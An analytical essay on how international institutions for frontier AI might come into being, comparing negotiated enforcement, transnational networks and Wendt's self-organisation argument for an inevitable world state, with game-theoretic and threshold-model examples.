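# How international institutions for frontier AI come into being: self-organisation among states or growth through transnational networks

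## International institutions and what has to be explained about their origin

International institutions are lasting sets of rules and roles that govern the conduct of states or their agencies. Some have a headquarters and a staff, like the World Trade Organization, while others have neither, like the old rule that a host country does not arrest a foreign ambassador. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how such institutions form when there is no authority above states to create them. Since 2023, governments, scientists and companies have been founding and proposing institutions for artificial intelligence, so the disagreement now bears on the practical question of where a body with real authority over the most advanced AI could come from.

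Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of developing them. Which systems qualify changes as the technology advances, so the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the term by capability rather than by a fixed threshold of computing power. A few companies develop these systems. The leading ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American, and China is the only other major player, as The Irish Times noted in *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

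As of December 2026, the United Nations has a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, several countries' testing institutes have formed a network, and 29 countries have signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. None of these bodies can make a developer or a state stop a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that none of the national safety and evaluation institutes it covered had enforcement powers either. The nearest exception is the European AI Office, which can act on what it finds, but its powers come from European Union law and concern models offered on the European market.

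Most proposals also stop short of such a power. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), more than twenty leaders asked UN members in September 2026 to explore a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states. The text does not mention halting anything. OpenAI had gone further in June, proposing an organisation that would make it possible to coordinate a slowdown in frontier development, as Gizmodo reported.

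National governments, by contrast, can intervene. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-2026 US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of a third. These interventions affected only access to finished models, but no international body could have restricted even that. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN panel, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that the "brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them.

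### A scale of authority

In international relations, anarchy is the absence of any authority above states that can enforce rules on them. It does not mean disorder. Its counterpart, sovereignty, is the supreme legal authority, backed by coercion, that a state holds over its own population and territory. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of sovereignty in *Leviathan* (1651). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* points out that Hobbes considered leagues between states both lawful and profitable, at least "for the time they last", though readers often take him to have thought cooperation between sovereigns hopeless.

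So international institutions can have a good deal of authority without being a government over governments. The table below ranks arrangements by what a state risks when it refuses to comply.

| Arrangement | Familiar example | What a state risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| No shared rule | The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 | Only that its rivals build more ships |
| International institution without an organisation | Diplomatic immunity | Other states may treat its own diplomats the same way |
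| Government network | The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | Foreign supervisors and markets may trust its banks less |
| Intergovernmental organisation | The World Trade Organization | The organisation can authorise the injured member to retaliate with tariffs |
| Intergovernmental organisation with binding law and a court | The European Union | The court can fine the government, but nobody can send troops to collect |
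| World state | None has ever existed | The world state can stop it by force, and has the right to |

In a government network, officials such as regulators or judges work regularly with their counterparts in other states, usually without a treaty. The Basel Committee, for example, brings together central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions and writes common standards, but regulating the banks remains largely a national responsibility, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Can Say No?*. An intergovernmental organisation is more formal. States establish it by agreement, and it has members and a permanent secretariat. The political scientist Alexander Wendt defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Such a state need not have a single government or army.

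The last step on the scale is by far the largest. The European Union makes law for its members, yet it had no power to stop Britain from joining the war in Iraq. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) uses this example to distinguish even the strongest existing form of shared governance from a state. Every row of the table except the bottom one describes anarchy in the technical sense.

The table has no row for a regime complex, which is a set of overlapping institutions in one field with no clear hierarchy among them, as in the governance of the environment or the internet. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that AI already had one. A regime complex can include bodies from several rows, and it can gain many more without moving down the table, because a dozen advisory bodies together still cannot give orders.

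An international body with power over training runs would not need authority in any other field. With legal powers similar to the European Union's, it could order a pause and fine those who ignored it. Whether that would be enough depends on what happens when a great power ignores both the order and the fine.

### Four questions about origin

Someone who asks how an institution came about may want to know why it appeared at all, why it appeared when it did, why it took the form it did, or why it has lasted. A good answer to one of these questions can be no help in answering the others.

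The popular explanation for international institutions is crisis, which mostly explains when they arise. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, holds that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis": the First World War preceded the League of Nations, the Second preceded the United Nations, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that crises bring about such change by shortening the time for decisions, weakening vetoes and making coordination look like the way out.

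But the nuclear case also shows that a crisis is not enough to create an institution. The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic weapons failed in late 1946, little more than a year after Hiroshima. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 with far more modest powers. The same shock prompted both efforts, so something else must explain why only the later one succeeded. Chesterman himself contrasts the swift agreement to protect the ozone layer with climate change, where action has been slow and difficult even though scientists broadly agree on the problem.

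Tallberg and colleagues group the standard theories of why institutions appear by whether they emphasise power, interests or ideas. Theories of power hold that major states build institutions that favour the outcomes they want. Theories of interest explain institutions by the obstacles that keep states from gains they could share, such as poor information about one another or doubts about whether promises will be kept. Theories of ideas emphasise norms and the people who spread them.

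These theories can all imply that a body was bound to appear and still differ about its form. There might be one central organisation, as in trade, or many parallel ones, and the rules might be binding ("hard law") or take the form of guidelines and declarations ("soft law"). A theorist of interests will expect the form to depend on the problem, for instance on how many states are involved and how uncertain they are. A theorist of power will first ask what the strongest state wanted.

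Why an institution lasts also needs a separate explanation from why it was created. In July 2026 Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, called the United Nations "the sum of 193 member states" and added, "We would never be able to build this again." Stokel-Walker (2026), who reported the remark in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, treats it as an admission of weakness. If Baerbock is right, the UN has outlasted the conditions that produced it in 1945, so something else must now sustain it.

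Bank supervision in New York similarly began as an agreement among the banks themselves and was later based on statute. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, before the United States had a central bank, the city's clearing house examined its member banks when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed.

All four questions are about what causes institutions to form, not whether they would be good. The two are easy to confuse because so much writing on AI governance goes straight from the claim that the world needs a body to a design for it. Chesterman objects that showing why "we" need global governance of AI does not explain why those who hold power would create it. The same gap appeared around 1960, when the American theorists Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau both concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary. Neither could explain how one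 would come about, given that Washington and Moscow would never agree to it, and no world state was formed.

The confusion can also run the other way. If someone proved that a world state was coming, Immanuel Kant's fear that a universal monarchy would decay into "soulless despotism" would be just as serious and more urgent.

### Coordination problems and enforcement problems

Whether states need an authority above them to keep a rule depends on what each would gain by breaking it. Two small games illustrate this. In each cell of both tables, the first number is what state A gets and the second is what state B gets.

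In a coordination problem, all parties gain from following the same rule and none gains by breaking it alone. For example, two states that want to warn each other about AI accidents face a coordination problem if they must choose between two formats for the reports.

| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A uses format 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A uses format 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Once both states use format 1, a state that switches on its own sees its payoff drop from 3 to 0, so nobody has to enforce the rule. The states may well disagree over which format to adopt, particularly if one of them already uses format 1 at home and would get 4 from it. Even so, the state that loses this dispute does better to accept the other's choice and get 3 than to hold out and get 0.

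In an enforcement problem, all states gain from a rule, but each gains more by breaking it while the others comply. The rule could be a limit on training runs, for example.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 5 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by cheating. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cheat and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had complied. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. With many players it becomes the free-rider problem, in which everyone waits for someone else to contribute.

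An authority could change these payoffs by catching a cheat with probability *p* and then imposing a penalty *f*. Cheating on a partner who complies would bring 5 − *pf* on average, which is less than the 3 from complying only if *pf* is greater than 2. The penalty must therefore exceed 2 if the authority catches every cheat, and 4 if it catches half of them. Better inspection can make up for weaker punishment to some extent, and vice versa, but a rule with neither leaves the original payoffs unchanged. Under anarchy, nobody has the power to inspect or punish until states or someone else creates it.

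Rosenbacke and colleagues describe frontier AI in these terms, since each company can slow its own work but not that of others, and the same is true of countries. This reading is plausible, but it assumes that a government gains more by cheating alone than by complying when the other side complies. If a government came to believe that racing ahead alone was dangerous to itself, its payoff for cheating alone might fall from 5 to 2. Compliance would then be the best reply to compliance (3 against 2), and cheating would remain the best reply to cheating (1 against 0). Each side would need assurance that the other would comply more than it would need a threat of punishment.

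The table also treats the two sides as equals, though the leading state may not see them that way. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a hotline for dangerous AI incidents, which is fairly close to a coordination problem. But Donald Trump ruled out deeper cooperation. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to The Irish Times.

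### Three accounts

One account of how institutions arise follows almost directly from these tables. In this account, governments see that they are stuck with payoffs of 1 and 1, and they negotiate an institution that monitors for cheating and penalises it. They create the institution deliberately, and its form reflects the problem and the strength of the parties.

A second account holds that institutions begin below the level of governments, as officials, experts and citizens work together across borders. The habits and rules they develop gain authority over time, often without a founding treaty. The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter has studied the networks of government officials. Cosmopolitans, who hold that individuals as well as states should have standing in global institutions, have concentrated on the citizens.

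In the third account, institutions can arise without anyone intending to build them. They arise through self-organisation, in which local interactions produce system-wide order without a central designer. In the boldest version of this account, Wendt argues that the struggle of peoples and states for recognition under anarchy will end in a world state whether or not anyone seeks one.

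## Self-organisation as a way of explaining political order

Wendt's argument for a world state depends on the general theory of self-organisation, in which each part of a system follows local rules, reacting only to its immediate surroundings. In the best-known example, Adam Smith's "invisible hand", buyers and sellers each look for a good price and together match the supply of bread to the demand for it. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, takes a second example from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described the balance of power in the same way. Each government arms itself or finds allies against whichever neighbour it fears, and a balance emerges though none aimed for one.

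Order of this kind grows through feedback. Negative feedback counteracts a change and so tends to keep a system as it is, as when one state's growing power drives its neighbours to ally against it. Positive feedback amplifies a change. For example, the more people speak a language, the more reason others have to learn it. Beyond a tipping point, the change sustains itself and may transform the system. Both kinds of feedback are ordinary causes arranged in a loop, in which X causes Y and Y then strengthens or steadies X.

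### Schelling's neighbourhood

Wendt also illustrates self-organisation with a model by the economist Thomas Schelling. In Wendt's summary, the families in an all-white neighbourhood differ in how many black neighbours they will accept. A few leave when the first black family moves in, more leave after the second, and eventually the neighbourhood is entirely black, although hardly any of the white families objected to living in a mixed one.

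Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, found several possible outcomes. In the version closest to Wendt's summary, everyone would like to live in the same neighbourhood, but each person has a limit on the ratio of the other group to their own. People move out when the ratio exceeds their limit, the least tolerant first, and move in when it is within their limit. Suppose there are 100 white and 50 black people, and that in both groups the limits run evenly from two to one down to zero. Twenty-five of each could live together contentedly, but that mixture would also suit many white people who live elsewhere. As they move in, the least tolerant black residents leave, which worsens the ratio for those who stay, until the neighbourhood is all white. No mixture is stable in this example, and from a different starting point the neighbourhood ends up all black.

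Now suppose that both groups number 100 and that the limits run from five to one down to zero. The all-white and all-black outcomes are still stable, but so is a mixture of 80 and 80. The eightieth most tolerant white person has a limit of 5 × (1 − 0.8) = 1, which equals the ratio in the neighbourhood, so this person stays and the eighty-first does not come in. The same holds for the black residents. The outcome depends on who lives there at the start and how fast each group moves. Schelling noted that it often takes a large disturbance or concerted action to move a settled neighbourhood from one of these outcomes to another.

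Schelling also found that the same curves can describe people who prefer mixed neighbourhoods but will not accept being too small a minority. A segregated city is therefore poor evidence that its residents wanted segregation. Similarly, the survival of some 200 sovereign states does not prove that people want the world divided that way, nor would the emergence of a world state prove that anybody had sought it.

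### Ten states and a new organisation

The simpler model in Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) makes it easier to see how much depends on small differences. Granovetter defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must make a decision before that person does too, the point at which the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

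In a simple example, ten states are each deciding whether to join a new international organisation. Each state has a threshold, which is the number of other states that must have joined before it will. The thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one state at each, and no state leaves once it has joined. The state with threshold 0 joins first, so the state with threshold 1 joins too. There are now two members, which is enough for the state with threshold 2, and the process continues until all ten have joined.

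If the state with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and the others were unchanged, the first state would still join, but no other state would be willing to be the second member, so the organisation would stay at one. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6. A diplomat who judged the other nine governments correctly but took this one's threshold to be 1 would have predicted that all ten would join.

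*F(n)* is the number of states with a threshold of *n* or less. An organisation with *n* members stops growing when *F(n)* = *n*.

| Members, *n* | *F(n)* with thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | *F(n)* with thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 (growth stops) |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 (growth stops) | 10 (growth stops) |

In the right-hand column, membership can settle at either one or ten. The positive feedback is equally strong in both groups of states, so the outcome must also depend on the thresholds and the starting point. Diplomacy can affect it too. If the two states with a threshold of 2 promised each other to join together, each would be joining two others, the founder and its partner, and the other seven would follow.

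Chance can have the same effect as a promise. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make such cascades less sensitive to small differences in thresholds, and so easier to predict. In the example, if any second state joined by mistake, the remaining eight would follow. Accidents may therefore carry a system past a minor obstacle, which gives some support to the idea that history has a direction. But if the other nine states all had a threshold of 5, one mistaken entry would not lead any others to join.

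### What Wendt adds to reach a destination

Wendt accepts that feedback is not enough to show that self-organisation leads to an inevitable end, so he turns to Aristotle's theory of explanation. Aristotle distinguished four kinds of cause, which Wendt illustrates with the building of a house.

| Cause | In building a house | In Wendt's account of world politics |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The bricks and mortar | What the system consists of, which Wendt largely leaves aside |
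| Efficient | The labour of the workmen | What individuals and states do to one another |
| Formal | The blueprint | The shared rules and structure of the system |
| Final | The purpose of the people building it | The stable end-state toward which the system develops |

Modern scientists mostly recognise efficient causes, in which an earlier event produces a later one. A teleological explanation refers to a final cause, which is an end or purpose (*telos* in Greek).

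Wendt locates the formal cause in boundary conditions, which are features of a whole system, such as anarchy, that limit which interactions among its parts can persist. They can also make the parts what they are. For example, a person can be a slave only where slavery exists, and a government is sovereign in the eyes of other governments only because they share rules about what a sovereign state is. Wendt calls the influence of these conditions on the parts "downward causation", in contrast to upward causation, in which the parts produce a pattern by interacting.

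Wendt's main example comes from Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist who argued in 1979 that anarchy makes states balance against one another. In Waltz's theory, surrounding states eventually eliminate those that fail to balance, so only balancers remain. The survivors need not understand this or even intend to balance. Wendt compares anarchy here to a program that determines the result but not the steps that lead to it.

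Downward causation, however, mainly preserves a system and cannot explain why it changes, while positive feedback explains change but not its direction. Wendt therefore adds end-states, which self-organisation theorists call attractors. These are patterns that a system moves toward and tends to stay in. The first of four types is the fixed point, where a system comes to rest like a marble at the bottom of a bowl. A periodic attractor is a cycle that repeats, and a quasi-periodic attractor combines cycles that never quite line up again. Under a chaotic attractor, a system stays within limits but never settles into a regular cycle.

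Waltz and Wendt both hold that anarchy leads to a fixed point, which is continued anarchy for Waltz and a world state for Wendt. The theory of attractors is compatible with both outcomes, and also with a cycle in which world states form and break up forever. Wendt has to rule out continued anarchy and such a cycle with arguments about war, technology and what people want, because the theory of self-organisation cannot rule them out.

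In Wendt's account, instability moves a system toward its attractor. Boundary conditions never control everything that happens beneath them, and sometimes an uncontrolled development threatens the whole system. The structure then becomes more elaborate and constrains the parts more tightly. This may bring a period of calm, which Wendt calls a local attractor, but the new structure creates its own problems, which lead to further elaboration. The process ends only at a global attractor, where nothing within the system disturbs it. Wendt describes this process as "running to stand still". He applies it to world politics and identifies five stages, the last of which is the world state.

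### Kittens and zebras

A teleological process can be intentional, meaning that someone wants the end and acts to bring it about, as the builders of a house do. It can also be non-intentional, meaning that it has an end nobody pursues. A kitten does not try to become a cat, but it will become one unless disease or death intervenes. Wendt treats individual states as intentional, since they have goals and act on them, but treats the development of the system as non-intentional. Governments may therefore bring about a world state while trying to achieve something else.

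The other distinction is between evolutionary and developmental explanations. An evolutionary explanation accounts for how a population acquired a trait. For example, zebras have stripes because striped ancestors survived better, and modern states may have prevailed because a monopoly of force gave them an advantage over rivals without one. A developmental explanation accounts for how a single organism matures. Wendt chooses the developmental kind because there is only one international system, and because he thinks evolutionary teleology is really a form of efficient causation.

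This choice creates the most serious difficulty for Wendt's method. People know that kittens become cats because they have watched it happen many times, but nobody has watched a world system mature. Kittens also inherit their instructions for growing up from ancestors that survived to adulthood. A lineage whose embryos responded badly to disturbance would have died out. The international system has no ancestors, and there are no failed world systems whose disappearance would explain why this one responds to a threat by building more structure instead of collapsing or carrying on much as before. Wendt can still argue that anarchy has this effect, but he lacks the grounds for confidence that biologists have about embryos.

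### Does the end-state explain anything?

Wendt's best argument for explaining political order by its end-state is that many different routes can lead to the same outcome. Marbles released from any point on the rim of a bowl will settle at the bottom, and this can be predicted without tracing their paths. Similarly, if conquest, treaties or a long series of crises could each produce a world state, a history of the route actually taken would not explain why the others would have led there too.

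This does explain more, but it does not obviously require a final cause. Gravity and the shape of the bowl explain where every marble ends up. "They end up at the bottom" summarises the effect of these causes without adding another. The same is true of Waltz's balancers, since the elimination of weak competitors is an ordinary causal process, and Wendt grants that downward causation cannot operate without such a process.

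Paul Hartzog, another of Wendt's critics, has argued that Wendt describes teleonomy, not teleology. Fischer (2012), in *The Peace of Westphalia and the World State*, takes up this argument and defines teleonomy as goal-directed behaviour that adapts through feedback, without a preordained result. Part of the dispute is verbal, since Fischer equates teleonomy with Wendt's non-intentional teleology. The substantive disagreement is over whether the system has a fixed end. Fischer accepts self-organisation and downward causation but holds that the international system just keeps adapting, so a world state is possible but not inevitable. One can therefore accept most of the mechanisms Wendt proposes without accepting his conclusion.

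An older objection is that teleology makes the future cause the present. Wendt replies that the causal influence comes from the boundary conditions that constitute the end-state, not from the end-state itself, so the dispute is really about whether wholes can influence their parts. This reply succeeds only if those conditions already exist. The boundary conditions of a finished world state, such as a single authority over the use of force, do not exist yet and cannot affect anybody. If Wendt means that the anarchy that exists today pushes states toward a world state, his theory needs no backward causation, but it becomes a claim about the effects of present conditions, which critics can examine like any other.

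### Accidents and lock-in

Path dependence raises a different problem. A process is path-dependent when early, perhaps accidental, events set its course and positive feedback then makes that course hard to change. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. Manufacturers adopted it so that typists would not jam their machines, and it outlasted the typewriter because so many people had already learned it. Dillon Stone Tatum argues in E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* that this defeats teleology. Wendt relies on positive feedback, but such processes, he says, can be explained only afterwards, because a random event may at any time send them down another path. Tatum also cites the economist Timur Kuran, who argued that the revolutions of 1989 surprised observers because nobody could see how close people were to joining a revolt. Those hidden tipping points are thresholds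 like the ones in the ten-state example.

Tatum goes too far in concluding that teleology is impossible. Kittens still grow into cats despite all kinds of accidents, and a marble knocked sideways still rolls to the bottom. Accidents change the final outcome only where the system has more than one place to settle, as in Schelling's neighbourhoods, or where the shock destroys the system. Wendt concedes in an endnote that a shock of the second kind, such as an asteroid, a plague or an ecological collapse, could prevent a world state. He therefore claims only that a world state is inevitable other things being equal, which is a good deal weaker than his title suggests.

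Wendt cannot concede the first possibility. He must show that every arrangement short of a world state is unstable in the long run, because a single permanent alternative would make the outcome a matter of luck. Tatum does not identify such an alternative. But the models in this section have several stable outcomes under quite ordinary assumptions, so Wendt needs to show that world politics has only one. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, also objects to the word "inevitable", arguing that it neglects human agency.

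### What would count against the theory

Wendt admits it is hard to test a claim about an end the world has not reached. He suggests three kinds of evidence but says none would be decisive.

One piece of evidence is the long-run record of political units. If authority has tended to consolidate into larger units, as the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimates suggest, that supports a developmental process. A lasting trend toward smaller units should count against it, but Wendt also regards the break-up of empires as progress toward a world state, because peoples who have won recognition can later bind themselves by consent. If both consolidation and fragmentation fit the theory, the number of states is a weak test of it.

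Wendt also proposes looking at how existing states formed, on the assumption that the same logic worked on a smaller scale within regions. Fischer's history of the territorial state provides a partial test. Scholars often date the sovereign state from the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, but Fischer places that settlement in the middle of a process that took centuries and was driven by population growth, trade, the spread of ideas and the Reformation. Fischer also argues that the territorial state's victory over city-states and confederations was not inevitable. People in 1648 did not foresee that victory, but this is weak evidence against Wendt, because a process can have a fixed end that nobody inside it can see. Stronger evidence would be regions that faced similar pressures but settled permanently into different forms.

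The third kind of evidence is computer simulation, for which Wendt cites work by Lars-Erik Cederman. A simulation that ended in a single state would show that the mechanism can work. But Schelling's results show that changing the assumptions can add or remove a stable outcome, so the simulation would support inevitability only if its result held across a wide range of rules and starting points. A model that usually settled into several lasting blocs would be evidence against Wendt.

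The discovery that would most damage Wendt's theory is an anarchy that had stopped generating threats, in which sovereign states lived in secure peace. Wendt maintains that such a peace could not last, but he sets no limit on how long it might take to fail. He guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 years, but says his argument does not depend on this. If the world still consists of sovereign states in 2103, his guess will have been wrong, but that will not count against the theory.

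## Wendt's argument that interaction between states ends in a world state

Wendt argues that a world state is the only stable outcome of world politics because every arrangement short of one eventually breaks down. The argument has five premises.

1. People want physical safety, but they also want others to recognise them as independent subjects, and so do the states they form.
2. Under anarchy, states can pursue both aims by force.
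3. Because states fear one another, they keep developing more destructive weapons, so force becomes more costly to use.
4. No arrangement is stable in the long run if some people's recognition depends on the goodwill of others.
5. Only a world state can make recognition enforceable for everyone, and nothing inside such a state would bring it down.

If all five are true, the world will end up with a single state unless an outside disaster prevents it. Immanuel Kant and G. W. F. Hegel, the German philosophers on whom Wendt draws most, rejected this conclusion. Kant expected history to lead to a peaceful federation of republics, while Hegel expected separate states that would still sometimes fight. Wendt agrees with them that conflict drives history, but he thinks it can give states a common identity, which Kant did not expect, and that modern weapons have made war far more destructive than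 Hegel foresaw.

In a draft from January 2003, Wendt guessed that a world state would arrive within 100 years. In the article published that December, he changed the figure to "100–200(?) years". The published guess would therefore be wrong only if there were still no world state in 2203.

### What would have to change

Wendt follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining a state as a monopoly on legitimate force. For the whole world to meet this definition, states would have to stop seeing one another as physical threats and expect to settle their disputes peacefully. They would also have to treat an attack on any of them as an attack on all. Finally, they would need a procedure for deciding how to use their combined force, with decisions that bind even the states that voted against them. An alliance can satisfy the first two conditions, but also meeting the third would make its members parts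 of a larger state.

Countries in a world state could keep their own cultures, economies and local politics. They could even keep their armies, with the world state subcontracting operations to them much as NATO does. The world state would not need a president or a cabinet, as long as some form of deliberation produced binding decisions. Wendt wrote that the European Union was already not far from meeting these requirements in its region. This was generous, since Wendt requires states to give way only on the use of force, and the Union could not keep Britain out of the Iraq war.

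Wendt also considers looser arrangements, such as a federation without a monopoly of force, but expects them to be temporary because none could hold a Great Power to account for its violence.

### The struggle for recognition

For Wendt, recognising others means accepting that they have a legitimate standing of their own, which limits what one may do to them. A master can do as he likes with a slave, and a soldier may kill an enemy, because neither the slave nor the enemy has this standing. Wendt separates "thin" recognition, the legal status of an independent person or state, from "thick" recognition, which is respect for what makes someone special. A nation that wants the world to treat it as a Great Power seeks thick recognition. Such demands have no natural limit and would continue under a world state, but Wendt's theory requires only that people pursue them without violence.

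The premise that unequal recognition is unstable comes from Hegel's story of the master and the slave. The master forces the slave to acknowledge him, but he gets little satisfaction from it because he considers the slave worthless. Only acknowledgement freely given by an equal would satisfy him. Wendt adds the more practical reason that ruling by coercion takes more resources than ruling by consent.

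Yet slavery, caste and empire have lasted for centuries. Wendt replies that people may put survival first, may have learned to think they deserve no better, or may be unable to organise a revolt. He argues that the desire for recognition still undermines such systems in the long run. This is plausible, but it makes the premise hard to test, because Wendt takes revolt as evidence of the desire for recognition, and where there is no revolt he can say that people have the same interest without perceiving it.

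Recognition also has to turn rivals into partners. In Wendt's account, two parties that accept each other's status become a "we", at least with respect to that status. When European states recognised one another's sovereignty in 1648, they also became members of a rule-governed society that they were willing to defend together against outsiders such as the Ottoman Empire. Wendt thinks the same process can eventually include everyone. He regards a border as a form of unequal recognition, because in wartime people may be killed merely for belonging to the state on the other side.

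In *Freedom, the State, and War*, Lee reads Hegel as suggesting the opposite of Wendt's conclusion. For Hegel, freedom becomes real only within the institutions of a particular state. Citizens who feel at home in those institutions have more reason to fight for them, so their state may become more confrontational abroad. The struggle for recognition could therefore succeed inside every country and leave the countries more divided. Wendt answers that states will become less self-sufficient as war becomes more destructive. But more destructive wars may only make a proud state more careful about when it fights.

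### Weapons and the size of states

John Herz first linked weapons to the size of states, arguing in 1957 that the territorial state was losing its ability to protect its people, and Daniel Deudney later developed the idea. Thomas Hobbes had held that individuals need a common ruler because even the weak can kill the strong, whereas states are harder to kill and can tolerate anarchy. According to Deudney, whose argument Wendt summarises, nuclear missiles have removed this difference. States used to be like billiard balls, which survive collisions, and are now more like eggs. Deudney also argues that, as a general rule, the more destructive weapons become, the larger a political unit must be to provide security. Gunpowder and artillery helped the stronger European states expand at the expense of weaker ones, and nuclear weapons make the whole planet the appropriate size.

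In his book *Bounding Power*, Deudney proposes a world republic that would restrain and divide power as the American founders tried to do. He thinks such a republic would be useful but is not inevitable. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, he believes states may choose to go on living under anarchy even though it will sooner or later end in nuclear war.

Wendt tries to close this gap by treating new weapons as a product of anarchy itself. The mechanism is the security dilemma, in which a state unsure of its neighbour's intentions arms itself, the neighbour, equally unsure, arms in response, and both feel less safe. Better weapons may decide a war, so once one state improves its arsenal, the others must catch up or risk defeat. Weapons therefore become more destructive even if every government wants only to defend itself.

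This is a reasonable account of arms races, but Wendt concedes that it does not lead to a world state. He takes two difficulties from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, the first of which is deterrence. In Hobbes's state of nature, a killer can hope to get away with it, whereas a state that starts a nuclear war with another nuclear power must expect to be destroyed too. Governments may therefore prefer a nuclear stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War.

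*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* replies that deterrence would have to work for as long as rival states exist. The Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war over an issue that did not threaten the basic security of either. This danger is a good reason to want something better than deterrence, but not a good reason to expect states to build it.

Kavka also argues that Hobbes explained why people should obey an existing ruler, but not how frightened people could create one. Each may fear that the others will break the agreement, which is the enforcement problem again. Even if they all agreed, they would have to arm soldiers and police, who would need someone to restrain them, and so on without end.

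### How much solidarity would be enough?

Wendt believes states can leave anarchy through a change in what they want. States that recognise one another may come to care about one another's fate, whereas Hobbes's individuals are as selfish after they create a state as they were before.

The earlier enforcement problem shows roughly how much states would have to care about each other. Each state got 3 if both complied and 1 if both cheated. If only one cheated, it got 5 and the other got 0. Suppose each state now values a gain to the other at a fraction *w* of an equal gain to itself. If the other side complies, complying is worth 3 + 3*w* and cheating is worth 5, so complying is better when *w* is above two thirds. If the other side cheats, complying is worth 5*w* and cheating is worth 1 + *w*, so complying is better when *w* is above one quarter. Once *w* is above two thirds, each state will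 comply whatever the other does.

Nobody has to enforce the rule at that point, so solidarity is an awkward solution for Wendt. States that cared this much about one another could keep the peace without a world state, and if they cared much less, they would have trouble agreeing to create one. He therefore has to explain why states that already protect one another would go on to form a world state.

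### The five stages

Wendt divides the route to a world state into five stages. They follow a logical order rather than a timetable, so the world could skip a stage or fall back. He claims only that two steps forward will eventually follow any step back.

| Stage | What holds it together | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Enemies keep one another in check by force | One conquers the other, or both wear themselves out |
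| Society of states | States recognise one another's sovereignty | Limited wars become too costly, and people object to dying in them |
| World society | States settle their disputes without violence | An aggressor appears, and nobody has a duty to help the victim |
| Collective security | All members defend any member under attack | Members can leave, rearm or withdraw their recognition |
| World state | Enforceable law protects individuals and states | Nothing from inside, according to Wendt |

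In a system of states, a strong state may conquer a weaker enemy. If one state conquered all the others, the world would have a single ruler without passing through the middle stages. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell once defended a version of this route. Russell thought nuclear weapons had made a global government immediately necessary and saw no prospect of general disarmament, so he argued for war on the Soviet Union.

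Wendt regards a world empire as unstable unless the conqueror recognises the conquered as full subjects. Otherwise the conquered will eventually try to break away, and if they succeed, anarchy will return. If the Axis powers had won the Second World War everywhere, Wendt thinks, they would have faced the same choice between recognising their subjects and losing them. The resistance to the American occupation of Iraq fits this expectation, but the occupiers did not rule the world, and the resistance could get help from abroad. Rebels against a world empire would have no foreign allies, so such an empire might last much longer than past empires. Wendt concedes that it could last for some time and that its subjects might even come to accept it as legitimate.

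If the two enemies are equally strong, neither can win. Preparing for war drains both until they see that the struggle is pointless and recognise each other, which frees resources for other purposes. Wendt offers this as a stylised account of the Peace of Westphalia in 1648.

The states are now rivals rather than enemies, so they may fight over a province but do not try to destroy one another. Better weapons make even these limited wars expensive, and citizens have less reason to die in them when their country's existence is not at stake. Wendt expects citizens to press this point on their leaders, who will become more cautious and eventually give up war. His argument resembles the theory that democracies do not fight one another partly because their voters have to fight and pay for wars. But Wendt does not want to rely on democracy, and he leaves open how a dictator's subjects would make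 themselves heard. This matters because an autocrat who can ignore casualties can keep fighting limited wars. Russia has accepted very heavy losses in the war over Ukrainian territory that it escalated in 2022. Wendt could call this a step back, but it would be surprising if citizens put strong pressure on leaders in every kind of state.

Once all states have given up violence, they form a world society. But a revolution might bring an aggressive government to power in one of them, and the states have promised only not to attack each other. They have not promised to help a state that is attacked. Wendt uses an example with three states to explain why they would start to do so. A and B are at peace and no longer need to guard their common border. When C threatens B, A is not in danger itself, but if B fell, A would have a hostile army on a border it had stopped defending. So A has a reason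 to help B, and B has the same reason to help A. Wendt adds that states that help each other will survive better than others, so the practice will spread.

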